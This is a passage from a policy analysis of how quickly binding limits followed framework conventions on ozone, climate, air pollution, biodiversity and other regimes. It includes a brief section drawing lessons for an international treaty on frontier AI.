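The first limits would not have restored the ozone layer, but the parties soon tightened them. In London in June 1990 they agreed that developed countries would phase out CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in November 1992 they moved that date up to 1996. They could do this quickly because the protocol allows "adjustments" to the limits on substances it already covers, and these bind every party without ratification. If consensus fails, two-thirds of the parties voting can adopt an adjustment, provided they represent at least half of the parties' consumption.

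Adding new substances and institutions required amendments, which took longer. According to a reprint of the treaty on the legal site zakonpravo.kz, the Copenhagen adjustments bound all parties from 22 September 1993, ten months after the meeting, whereas the London amendment, which added substances and a fund for developing countries, took more than two years to enter into force. Only 65 parties had ratified the London amendment by July 1993. In 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs in many uses and are powerful greenhouse gases. The WMO, the UN's weather agency, counts 164 ratifications.

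By November 2026 countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and the parties had agreed to provide the fund with US$695 million for 2027–2029. The UN's 2022 assessment, as cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, projected that if current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The executive summary of the next assessment is out, and the full report is expected at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

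Unusual weather made the 2026 Antarctic ozone hole the seventh largest in 48 years, but NOAA (2026), the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, still expects recovery later this century. The protocol exempts substances that factories use as raw material for other chemicals, on the assumption that only about 0.5% would leak. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that emissions of these substances are now delaying recovery.

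### The ozone hole

The ozone hole is the most familiar explanation for why binding cuts followed so quickly. In May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the 1960s, a loss that none of the models had predicted.

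The Antarctic ozone hole made the problem seem more urgent, but scientists had not established its cause when states adopted the protocol. Two weeks after the Montreal conference, an American-led expedition released results that firmly implicated chlorine. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalls in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the delegates based the controls on projections of gradual ozone loss around the world, not on the hole. The preamble accordingly describes the controls as "precautionary measures". The hole probably made it harder for governments to refuse a treaty, and it had a clearer influence on the phase-out they agreed in 1990, when its cause was known.

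### Producers, substitutes and American interests

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. According to Benedick, American producers dropped their opposition to further controls in 1986. They faced possible regulation at home after an environmental group sued the government, and preferred a treaty that would also bind their European competitors. DuPont said it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

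Substitutes were partly a result of the limits. In January 1985 Canada's expert said that alternatives for sprays were already cheaper than CFCs, while those for refrigeration and foam were costly. A treaty that required a 50% cut only after ten years gave companies a reason to invest in better substitutes and time to develop them. It was probably enough for governments that substitutes looked feasible.

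American cost-benefit estimates strongly favoured the Montreal Protocol. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the protocol's benefits to the United States at $3,575 billion and its costs at $21 billion, in 1985 dollars. It estimated that if the United States made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still be $1,373 billion, at the same cost. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), Cass Sunstein uses these figures to argue that the United States supported the protocol largely out of self-interest.

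The benefits consisted mostly of avoided deaths from skin cancer, many of them among people not yet born, so the totals depend heavily on how one values a life and discounts the future. But the benefits would exceed the costs even if the estimate were a hundred times too high. The EPA published these final figures in 1988, after the Montreal conference, though earlier work by American officials had produced similar results. The figures help explain why one powerful government pressed for deep cuts, but they are less helpful in explaining why the EEC gave up a proposal it had defended for years.

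### Barrett on the trade measures

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett gives the trade measures a central role. He argues that they removed the usual advantage of staying outside a treaty, because an outsider would lose access to the parties' markets. He also argues that the entry-into-force threshold ensured those markets would be large.

Suppose complying costs a country 5 units and losing all trade in the restricted goods costs it 10. If the parties make up a third of the world market, staying outside costs the country about 3.3 units, so it does better to stay out. If they make up two-thirds, staying outside costs about 6.7, so joining is cheaper. Each country that joins raises the cost for those still outside, so membership can grow without any party having to impose a ban for long.

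The trade measures convincingly explain how the protocol became nearly universal, though money also mattered. China attended the Vienna conference only as an observer and India did not attend, and both joined the protocol after the parties had created the fund in 1990. The trade measures explain less about why states agreed in 1987, since they were part of that agreement and the first import ban was not due until 1990. Some governments may have accepted the protocol because they feared separate American trade sanctions, which members of Congress had proposed. Neither form of trade pressure came from the framework convention, which contained no trade restrictions.

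### What the framework itself contributed

The convention's legal force cannot explain the speed, because the convention did not enter into force until a year after the Montreal conference. The twentieth ratification it needed came only in June 1988, nine months after Montreal. Because a state had to join the convention to join the protocol, the protocol may well have helped bring the convention into force.

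The negotiations for the framework were more useful than the treaty they produced. The draft protocol of January 1985 already had articles on reporting, technical assistance, the secretariat, meetings and finance. The Montreal Protocol has similar articles, so its negotiators could concentrate on the limits and the trade rules.

The target date in the resolution also contributed. Without it, governments that shared Japan's view would have had a good case for waiting for more science. But there was no penalty for missing the date, and the blocs had already failed to agree by an earlier deadline, the Vienna conference. Between 1985 and 1987, American industry changed its position and scientific findings became more alarming. The date ensured that a conference was in place where negotiators could act on these changes. Negotiators elsewhere have had target dates without such changes, and protocols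 under several other conventions took much longer.

Whether the failure to adopt a protocol at Vienna delayed limits on CFCs depends on what states would have adopted and how quickly they would have ratified it. The 1985 draft would have entered into force with the convention, provided nine states had ratified it. If states had ratified it at the pace they ratified the convention, it would have entered into force in September 1988, and the first cuts in CFC use would have been due two years later. The Montreal freeze began in July 1989, so on this assumption the failure caused no delay. If states had ratified a Vienna protocol as quickly as they ratified the Montreal one, it would have entered into force in mid-1986, with its first cuts due in mid-1988, about a year before the Montreal freeze.

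By adopting the convention alone, states therefore lost at most about a year of weaker controls. Several members of the Toronto group had already restricted sprays and would have had little more to do under the draft protocol. A protocol limited mainly to sprays could also have eased the pressure for a broader one, though the draft provided for regular review. Adopting the convention alone probably did little harm in this case, because governments resumed work on limits almost at once and circumstances soon favoured them.

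### The same conditions for frontier AI

Frontier AI resembles CFCs most clearly in that only a few companies in a few countries produce the most capable models. The resemblance is weaker once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because others can then copy and run it. A greater difficulty is that a limit on what AI systems can do may remove the capability that companies and armed forces want, whereas a refrigerator works just as well with another coolant. Governments also have no agreed estimate of the harm comparable to the EPA's for ozone, and a state that hopes to lead in AI may see a limit as a loss even if its rivals comply. Trade restrictions could be feasible where developers depend on a few suppliers of advanced chips, but the main producing countries would have to want them. A target date would be easy to copy, but the one set at Vienna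 came with a nearly complete draft and a short list of substances to control. Talks on AI limits have not yet produced either.

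## Why did binding limits on emissions come so slowly under the climate convention?

Critics of staging usually cite the climate regime. States adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) in May 1992, but the first binding limits on emissions did not apply until January 2008, nearly sixteen years later. The ozone regime took a little over four years to go from its convention to its first limits. The climate limits also bound only a minority of states. The Paris Agreement of 2015, which has since replaced them, does not require any country to reach a particular level of emissions.

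Emissions grew in the meantime. The table uses data from the Global Carbon Project's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026), multiplied by 3.664 to convert tonnes of carbon to tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2).

| Year | Event | Fossil CO2 emissions that year (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | States adopt the climate convention | 22.5 |
| 1995 | Berlin Mandate to negotiate limits | 23.5 |
| 1997 | States adopt the Kyoto Protocol | 24.4 |
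| 2005 | Kyoto enters into force | 29.6 |
| 2012 | Canada leaves Kyoto; the first limits expire | 35.0 |
| 2015 | States adopt the Paris Agreement | 35.4 |
| 2020 | Kyoto's second limits enter into force and expire | 35.2 |
| 2024 | Latest year in the data | 38.6 |

The low figure for 2020 is due to the pandemic. Emissions in 2024 were 71% higher than in 1992, and 54% of all fossil CO2 since 1850 dates from after 1992. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes for 2026, a fall of 0.4% that owes much to the oil shock from the Iran conflict. (That figure subtracts the CO2 that cement reabsorbs, so it is not directly comparable with the table.)

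### From Rio to Berlin

The convention gave all parties general duties, such as compiling inventories of their emissions and running national programmes to limit them. The developed countries in Annex I also had to adopt policies aimed at returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The European Community had wanted a binding target, but according to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*, the United States insisted that the aim stay non-binding. By 2000 American emissions were about 15% above the 1990 level. The Community roughly met the aim, helped by the collapse of East German industry and Britain's switch from coal to gas.

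The convention required its first COP to review whether the developed countries' commitments were adequate. But the COP could not meet until the convention was in force, so the review took place in Berlin in March and April 1995, almost three years after adoption. An alliance of small island states had already proposed a protocol in September 1994 that would require developed countries to cut their CO2 emissions by 20% by 2005.

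In Berlin the parties found the existing commitments inadequate and adopted the Berlin Mandate, a decision to negotiate "a protocol or another legal instrument" by 1997. The new instrument was to set numerical limits with dates for developed countries and add no new commitments for developing countries. The convention also required a second review of the commitments by the end of 1998. Developing countries feared that this review would lead to limits on their emissions, and the parties could not agree on a conclusion. They have carried the item over to each COP agenda since.

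### Kyoto's targets and their ratification

States adopted the Kyoto Protocol on 11 December 1997. Developed countries as a group were to cut their emissions of six greenhouse gases to at least 5% below 1990 levels, on average over 2008–2012. The European Community was to cut its emissions by 8%, the United States by 7%, and Japan and Canada by 6%. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, and Australia could emit 8% more than in 1990. Countries could also trade parts of their allowances.

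The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. The resolution opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or limit developed countries' emissions without new commitments for developing countries in the same period. The Berlin Mandate had already excluded such commitments. President Clinton signed the protocol in 1998 but did not send it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026) describes domestic opposition as centred on the exclusion of China, India and other large developing countries.

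The American refusal to ratify nearly prevented the Kyoto Protocol from entering into force. The protocol needed ratification by 55 countries, including Annex I countries that produced at least 55% of that group's CO2 emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36.1% of those emissions and Russia for 17.4%, which left the other Annex I countries with only 46.5%. Without the United States, the protocol therefore needed Russia, which waited until November 2004 to ratify. The European Union had agreed a few months earlier to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. Kyoto entered into force on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

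This wait left governments and companies unsure for years whether the limits would ever apply. It did not delay the limits themselves, because negotiators had decided in 1997 that they would start in 2008.

### Canada's exit and the second period

Canada's case shows that a binding limit may do little to restrain a government that no longer wants it. Canada emitted about 594 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 1990, and its allowance for the five years was five times 94% of that, or about 2,790 million tonnes. It was emitting roughly 700 million tonnes a year, which put it on course for about 3,500 million. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, put the cost of compliance at about C$14 billion, and the government gave notice of withdrawal. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the five-year period ended.

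The penalty for missing a target was a deduction of 1.3 times the excess emissions from the country's next allowance, so it had no effect on a country without a next allowance. The parties also adopted the penalty by a decision, although the protocol required an amendment for any legally binding consequence.

Most other countries with targets kept to them. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) finds that all 36 countries that took part to the end complied, though nine had to use the protocol's trading schemes. The targets required almost no effort from Russia and much of eastern Europe, because their industries had collapsed after 1990.

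In December 2012, in Doha, the parties agreed on a second set of limits for 2013–2020, averaging 18% below 1990 levels. Japan and Russia refused to take part, and the participating countries produced only around 15% of the world's emissions. Because the limits were an amendment to the Kyoto Protocol, three-quarters of its parties, or 144 states, had to accept them before they could enter into force. That happened on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period they covered. Until then, the participating states had mostly applied the limits voluntarily. Under the ozone protocol, by contrast, an adjustment to existing limits binds every party within months.

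### The Paris Agreement

Just Security traces the move away from Kyoto to the Copenhagen Accord of 2009 and a non-binding decision in Cancún a year later, which covered both developed and developing countries. The Cancún decision also quantified the convention's aim of preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate as a 2°C limit on warming, eighteen years after the convention was adopted.

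The Paris Agreement makes procedures binding but lets each government set its own target. Every party must submit a national target, called a nationally determined contribution, and replace it every five years. It must also report on its emissions and progress and pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" its target. A party breaches the agreement if it submits no target, but not if it tries in good faith and misses the one it set. The committee that oversees compliance cannot impose penalties.

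American law partly explains this design. Michael Gerrard, a law professor at Columbia University, told Carbon Brief that President Obama joined the Paris Agreement without Senate approval because, in the administration's view, it imposed no binding legal obligations on the United States. When the final draft used "shall" in the clause on developed countries' targets, the American delegation had it changed to "should". The framework convention also helped, since an American president could present Paris as an elaboration of a treaty the Senate had already approved. That argument would have been much harder to make for a second stage with new binding limits.

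The Paris Agreement entered into force less than eleven months after its adoption, while the Kyoto Protocol took seven years. Its goals of limiting warming to "well below" 2°C, and if possible 1.5°C, are more precise than anything in the convention, but a precise goal does not necessarily influence policy. In *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?*, Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025) searched nearly 700 environmental agreements for specific, ambitious goals without a matching legal duty. They found such goals in 80 treaties across eight regimes, but the goals could have influenced policy in only two regimes, those for the ozone layer and European acid rain. Even there, the goals mostly encouraged governments that already wanted to act.

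The Paris Agreement relies on governments to strengthen their targets over time, and one large emitter can set this back considerably. Harlan (2026), in *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress*, reports that the UN now expects 2.6°C of warming this century if other countries keep their pledges. The comparable estimate a year earlier, before the United States abandoned its pledge, was 0.3°C lower.

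### The country lists and the missing voting rule

One choice from the first stage that constrained later negotiations was the list of developed countries in Annex I. It named the 1992 members of the OECD, a group of rich democracies, and the former communist states of Europe. South Korea, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and China were not on it. Negotiators used the list in both the Berlin Mandate and the Kyoto Protocol to decide which countries would have limits. China produced about 11% of the world's fossil CO2 in 1990 and produces 32% today, according to the Global Carbon Project, yet the convention still groups it with poor countries that emit very little, such as Chad.

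The ozone protocol's consumption threshold for developing countries avoided this problem, because a country whose consumption rose above it lost its extra time to comply without a new negotiation. A similar threshold for emissions or income might have kept the climate lists up to date. China and India would probably have resisted one in 1992, since they could foresee their growth.

The lists recorded an existing conflict as much as they created one. At Kyoto, negotiators dropped even a draft article that would have let developing countries take on limits voluntarily, after China, India and others objected. Those governments had a serious argument, because the rich countries had caused most of the warming so far and had much higher emissions per person. They were very unlikely to have accepted limits in 1997 even if the convention had contained no lists. But the lists gave their refusal a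 basis in treaty law, which made it easier to maintain long after some of these countries had become rich. In Paris, negotiators finally stopped relying on the lists and asked every country for a target, but they had to leave the targets non-binding.

The other choice was to leave the voting rule open. The convention required the first COP to adopt rules of procedure, and Rule 42 of the draft listed several options for the voting majority. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters insisted on consensus for protocols. The rules themselves could be adopted only by consensus, so the objectors could block any voting rule they opposed. The COP has applied the draft rules, except Rule 42, at every session since 1995, so it decides by consensus. In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed amending the convention to allow a three-quarters vote as a last resort, but the parties have not adopted the amendment.

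In Copenhagen, a handful of states, including Bolivia, Sudan and Venezuela, used the consensus rule to block adoption of the accord that leaders of the main powers had drafted, so the COP could only "take note" of it. A year later in Cancún, the Mexican chair declared a similar package adopted over Bolivia's objection, on the grounds that consensus does not give one country a veto. Sue Biniaz, a former American climate negotiator, accordingly spoke to Carbon Brief of "consensus (or near consensus)". The number of objectors needed to block a decision therefore depends on which countries object and on whether the chair is willing to overrule them. A chair could hardly have overruled the United States or China in the same way.

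The consensus rule probably weakened the texts more than it delayed them. States adopted Kyoto by consensus despite the oil exporters' hostility, and no majority vote could have made the United States ratify it. A voting rule would have been more useful to a group of willing states that wanted a stricter protocol among themselves.

### Whether another form would have been faster

The dates allow a rough estimate of how much delay the staged form caused. States waited almost three years between the convention's adoption and the Berlin Mandate, mainly for ratifications and the first COP. The negotiations from Berlin to Kyoto took 32 months, about as long as the ozone regime took from Vienna to Montreal. Negotiators deliberately left the remaining ten years, from Kyoto to the first limits in 2008, for governments and industries to adjust, and a stand-alone treaty might well have done the same.

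Staging can therefore account directly for at most about three of the nearly sixteen years. If governments had wanted limits sooner, they could have avoided even that delay within a staged design by starting work on a protocol before the convention entered into force, as they did in the ozone talks.

Cutting emissions looked far more expensive, relative to its benefits, than protecting the ozone layer. Sunstein's comparison puts the benefits of the ozone protocol to the United States at about 170 times the costs. For Kyoto, it cites estimates by economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer of $12 billion in benefits and $325 billion in costs. Later estimates of climate damage are much higher, and these figures count only the small effect of Kyoto's own cuts. Still, an American government that believed figures like these had no self-interested reason to ratify. Fossil fuels also supplied most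 of the world's energy, and in the 1990s nobody could offer a cheap substitute, as DuPont could for CFCs.

Shipping is a partial test, because states regulate ships' emissions under a different kind of treaty. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, can amend its pollution rules by a two-thirds vote, and the amendments bind every party unless enough of them object. In 2025 its members were about to adopt binding measures on greenhouse gases. Carbon Brief reports that the Trump administration threatened supporters with tariffs and the loss of visa rights, and the members postponed the decision. The IMO had much better procedures than the climate COP, but they did not overcome a powerful state's opposition.

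In *Three Decades of Climate Mitigation* (2021), Isak Stoddard, Kevin Anderson and twenty-one other researchers ask why emissions were still rising and had reached 60% above their 1990 level. They review nine kinds of explanation, including international climate governance, the fossil fuel industry, geopolitics, economic thinking and inequality. In their view, power connects most of these explanations, above all the power of interests that profit from the existing energy system. Their review is severely critical of the climate regime, but it gives little support to the idea that a different type of treaty would have worked. The same interests would have lobbied against a stand-alone treaty, and more urgently if it had contained limits from the start.

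The strongest reply to Stoddard and colleagues is that emissions might have risen faster without the treaties. Nada Maamoun's *The Kyoto Protocol: Empirical Evidence of a Hidden Success* (2019) estimates that countries with Kyoto targets emitted about 7% less than they would have without them. *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012), by Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr, finds a similar fall in domestic emissions, but no fall when it includes the emissions from making imported goods. Countries with targets seem to have bought more of their carbon-intensive goods from countries without them. If so, Kyoto's main weakness was its narrow membership, which resulted from the lists and the American refusal.

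More recent trends support the reply. Total CO2 emissions, including those from deforestation and other land use, grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before, according to the Global Carbon Project. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) counts 40 economies that cut their fossil CO2 emissions while growing in 2016–2025, up from 22 in the previous decade. Joanna Depledge, one of Stoddard's co-authors, told Carbon Brief in 2026 that the climate treaties had in a way "already done their job".

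It is uncertain how much of this the treaties caused. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that solar, wind and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add. These technologies spread largely because subsidies in Germany and elsewhere, and mass production in China, made them cheap. Kyoto and Paris probably encouraged some of those policies, but the pattern still fits Downs's view that states change course mainly when prices change.

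Villalobos and Maas warn that a framework convention on AI could be ineffective, "like many framework conventions before it", unless it also contains strong obligations on some issues. But in 1992 the United States, the largest emitter, refused a limit on emissions. The realistic alternatives to the climate convention were a binding treaty without the United States or no treaty. A binding treaty would have held the European Community to a target that it roughly met anyway. Its main value would have been that other countries could join later, but Kyoto's troubles with trade and membership suggest that they would have joined slowly without some pressure on those outside the treaty.

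### The legal force of general duties

General duties can matter more in court than in negotiations. On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave a unanimous advisory opinion on states' obligations regarding climate change. The UN General Assembly had asked for it on the initiative of Vanuatu, a Pacific island state.

The court held that the climate convention's general duties are legal obligations, including the duty to adopt measures that contribute to limiting emissions. It also narrowed the freedom that governments thought they had under the Paris Agreement. A party may choose its own target, but it must exercise due diligence, meaning the care reasonably expected of a state with its means and responsibilities. Its target must represent its highest possible ambition, and all the parties' targets together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Each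 party must also take measures capable of achieving its target. A state that fails to protect the climate, for example by subsidising fossil fuels or licensing new exploration, may be acting unlawfully. It may also owe compensation if an injured state can show a sufficiently direct causal link between that failure and the injury.

The Paris text mentions two temperatures. The court arrived at the lower one, 1.5°C, partly by treating later COP decisions that focused on it as agreements among the parties about what their treaty means. The "common understanding" on sulphur had worked the same way.

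The opinion undercuts the claim that a government can defend any conduct as appropriate. But due diligence is not a binding limit, because a judge would have to decide case by case whether a government had done enough. The opinion itself is not binding, and a state can bring another before the court only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, which very few parties have done under the climate convention. The opinion also came 33 years after the convention was adopted.

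### The American withdrawal

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the convention, a step no other country had taken. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), a notice to the other parties, records that the United States gave formal notification on 27 February 2026 and that the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027. The United States is therefore still a party to the convention as of early December 2026. Its separate withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, notified a year earlier, took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations.

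The United States had already stopped taking part in the convention. Just Security and Carbon Brief report that in 2025 it failed to submit its mandatory emissions report and sent no delegation to the COP. It also stopped paying its share of the secretariat's core budget, normally about 22%, and took no part in the negotiations at the November 2026 COP in Turkey, according to Al-Monitor's *US lawmakers will go to UN climate talks in Turkey* (2026). Reporting is one of the convention's firmest duties, yet the United States faced no evident consequence for the breach.

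Leaving will not end all American obligations. In its 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice held that customary international law also requires states to prevent significant harm to the climate and to cooperate. Customary law binds states whether or not they join a treaty. A state outside the climate treaties that does not cooperate with their parties must show in some other way that its policies meet this standard. But the United States has not accepted the court's general jurisdiction since the 1980s, so another state would have difficulty suing it there.

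The main effect on the Paris Agreement is that rejoining it would take longer. President Biden rejoined in 2021 by depositing a document and waiting thirty days. Only parties to the convention can join Paris, so after February 2027 a new president would first have to rejoin the convention, which takes ninety days, and then deposit a second document and wait thirty days to rejoin Paris.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Senate would have to vote again before the United States could rejoin the convention. Biniaz and Jean Galbraith, a law professor, argue that the Senate's 1992 consent is still valid, while Depledge reads the rules as leaving "no way back". Gerrard notes that no court has ruled on the question. If a new vote is necessary, a president will need two-thirds of the Senate to rejoin the convention, but could then join the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote, even though its obligations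 are stricter.

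## How long have protocols taken under other conventions, and do they always come?

The Montreal Protocol entered into force less than four years after states adopted the ozone convention, while the Kyoto Protocol took almost thirteen years from the adoption of the climate convention. The table adds four other regimes to show which is more typical. Most of the dates come from treaty records such as the UN Treaty Collection's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*. The air pollution dates come mainly from Byrne's *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (2015), a review of that regime. Both columns of years are measured from the convention's adoption.

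| Convention and date of adoption | Protocol | Adoption | Entry into force | Years to adoption | Years to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution, Nov 1979 | Finance for monitoring | Sep 1984 | Jan 1988 | 4.9 | 8.2 |
| | Sulphur (first) | Jul 1985 | Sep 1987 | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| | Nitrogen oxides | Oct 1988 | Feb 1991 | 9.0 | 11.3 |
| | Volatile organic compounds | Nov 1991 | Sep 1997 | 12.0 | 17.9 |
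| | Sulphur (second) | Jun 1994 | Aug 1998 | 14.6 | 18.7 |
| | Persistent organic pollutants | Jun 1998 | Oct 2003 | 18.6 | 23.9 |
| | Heavy metals | Jun 1998 | Dec 2003 | 18.6 | 24.1 |
| | Gothenburg (several pollutants) | Nov 1999 | May 2005 | 20.0 | 25.5 |
| Conventional weapons, Oct 1980 | Protocols I–III | Oct 1980 | Dec 1983 | 0 | 3.1 |
| | Blinding lasers | Oct 1995 | Jul 1998 | 15.0 | 17.8 |
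| | Explosive remnants of war | Nov 2003 | Nov 2006 | 23.1 | 26.1 |
| Ozone, Mar 1985 | Montreal | Sep 1987 | Jan 1989 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Climate, May 1992 | Kyoto | Dec 1997 | Feb 2005 | 5.6 | 12.8 |
| | Paris Agreement | Dec 2015 | Nov 2016 | 23.6 | 24.5 |
| Biodiversity, May 1992 | Cartagena | Jan 2000 | Sep 2003 | 7.7 | 11.3 |
| | Nagoya | Oct 2010 | Oct 2014 | 18.4 | 22.4 |
| Tobacco, May 2003 | Illicit trade | Nov 2012 | Sep 2018 | 9.5 | 15.3 |

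Sixteen of these instruments came after their conventions. The median time from the convention's adoption to the protocol's entry into force was 17.8 years, and the range was from 3.8 years, for the unusually fast Montreal Protocol, to 26.1 years. Ten of the sixteen took longer than the Kyoto Protocol.

That median exaggerates how long states wait for their first specific obligations. Half of the sixteen protocols belong to the air pollution convention, whose parties kept adding new subjects, such as heavy metals after sulphur. Counting only the first later protocol with substantive obligations under each convention (the sulphur protocol, for example, rather than the one that funds monitoring), the median falls to 12 years, with a range of 3.8–17.8 years.

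Even this figure depends on how the weapons convention is counted, because it opened for signature with three protocols already attached, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*. If those count as its first protocols, the median is 9.6 years. Six conventions are too few to support an estimate more precise than "about a decade".

### Where the count starts

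Villalobos and Maas use a different measure, the time from the convention's entry into force to the protocol's. They put it at ten years for Cartagena, eleven for Kyoto, twenty-one for Nagoya and twenty-two for Paris, but only four months for Montreal, though the exact dates give just over three. The Montreal Protocol entered into force nearly four years after the ozone convention was adopted.

Both figures are correct, and they differ by the time the ozone convention took to enter into force. Counting from entry into force makes a protocol seem to follow faster when states are slow to ratify the convention. That count is a reasonable way to judge how well a working institution produces new law. For anyone worried about harm in the meantime, the count should start no later than the convention's adoption, since the harm continues while parliaments consider ratification.

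How long a protocol took also depends on which end date is used. A protocol can enter into force years before its limits apply, as the Kyoto Protocol did, and some states ratify much later still. The UN Treaty Collection's *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* shows that the Gothenburg Protocol, which needed sixteen ratifications, entered into force in 2005, but Greece and Ireland ratified it only in 2023, Austria in 2024 and Italy on 24 December 2025, twenty-six years after signing it. Poland signed in 2000 and still has not ratified.

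### Biodiversity: two protocols and the exporters who stayed out

According to the preamble to the *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity decided on 17 November 1995 to negotiate a protocol on modified organisms. This was three and a half years after the convention's adoption. The negotiations took a little over four years, and ratification took nearly four more.

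The Cartagena Protocol lets countries decide whether to import living modified organisms intended for release into the environment, such as seed for planting. Before the first shipment, the exporting side must notify the importing country and supply information about the risks. The importing country then has 270 days to accept, refuse or set conditions, and failing to reply does not count as consent. LegaCarta's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity* describes this as a power to ban imports even without scientific evidence of harm. The protocol's text is slightly narrower because the decision must rest on a risk assessment, but a country may refuse even when the extent of the harm is uncertain.

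Crops shipped for food, animal feed or processing, which make up most of the trade, go through a much lighter procedure. Negotiators accepted this to get the main exporters to agree. Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay, known as the Miami Group, resisted the draft at the conference in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, and the talks broke down. States adopted the protocol in Montreal eleven months later.

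Despite the concession, most of the exporters did not join. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol* lists 173 parties, but the only Miami Group member among them is Uruguay, which ratified in 2011. Argentina, Canada and Chile signed but never ratified. Australia and the United States did not sign, and the United States could not have joined because it never ratified the parent convention. Russia is not a party either.

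The absence of exporters such as Canada did less damage to the Cartagena Protocol than the American absence did to Kyoto. A Canadian company that wants to sell modified seed in a country that belongs to the protocol still has to satisfy that country's rules, whether or not Canada is a party. The importing country can refuse the seed without Canada's consent. A cap on the training of frontier AI models would be more like a limit on production, which doesn't work without the consent of the producing country.

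The Nagoya Protocol of 2010 concerns genetic resources, such as a plant from which a company hopes to develop a drug. A user generally needs prior consent from the country that provides the resource and must agree with it on how to share any benefits. Each party must check that users on its territory obtained their material lawfully. The protocol sets no percentage for the provider's share, so the two sides negotiate it case by case. It has about 140 parties. The United States is again ineligible, and Australia, Canada and Russia had not ratified it by 2025.

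A third instrument, the Cartagena Protocol, shows that a timetable does not guarantee speed. It left open who should pay for damage from modified organisms, and required its parties to start work on the question at their first meeting and try to finish within four years. They first met in 2004 and adopted a supplementary protocol on liability in October 2010. The supplementary protocol took more than seven years to collect forty ratifications and entered into force in March 2018, eighteen years after states adopted the Cartagena Protocol. Only 55 of the Cartagena Protocol's 173 parties have joined it.

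### Air pollution: why the series worked

The air pollution convention has been the most productive of the six. All eight of its protocols entered into force, which Byrne calls an exceptional achievement. But at the start, polluting states including Britain and West Germany refused any target for sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. The convention obliged parties only to "endeavour to limit" air pollution as far as possible.

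In 1984, a year before the sulphur protocol, Sweden and other like-minded states, known as the "30% Club", declared that they would cut their sulphur emissions by 30%. The declaration was not binding, but it shamed reluctant governments, and the protocol adopted the same figure. West Germany had by then switched from opposing cuts to supporting them, after reports that acid rain was killing its forests. Britain, Poland, Spain, Yugoslavia and the United States stayed out of the protocol but did not prevent the others from concluding it. Although the convention's bodies could decide by majority vote, they nearly always worked by consensus. Byrne says this secured the participation of the willing but left membership incomplete. In the climate talks, oil exporters used the same consensus practice to hold up texts for everyone.

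The regime also had its own data, from a monitoring programme called EMEP that tracks pollutants across Europe. The first protocol dealt with the programme's financing. From the late 1980s scientists used such data to map "critical loads", the amount of pollution that an area can absorb without significant harm. Computer models then calculated where cuts would protect the most land at the lowest cost. This let negotiators set a separate target for each state instead of the same percentage cut for all. In the second sulphur protocol, Germany and the Nordic countries accepted cuts of around 80% from 1980 levels by 2000, while France and Britain had ten more years to make a similar cut. Poland's target was about 66% by 2010.

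Although modelling had shown what full protection would require, governments cited the cost and agreed to close only 60% of the gap between actual pollution and the critical loads. The European Commission declined to sign the Gothenburg Protocol in 1999 because it thought the targets too weak, and the EU joined only in 2003, after adopting stricter limits of its own.

The first sulphur protocol and the nitrogen oxides protocol each entered into force a little over two years after adoption, but the later ones took four to six years. Participation also narrowed as the obligations grew. The convention has 51 parties, while the Gothenburg Protocol has 33. By Byrne's account, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine ratified none of the protocols made after 1990, and Turkey has never ratified one that limits a pollutant. The poorer eastern states had little help with the cost, because the regime never set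 up a fund like the one under the Montreal Protocol.

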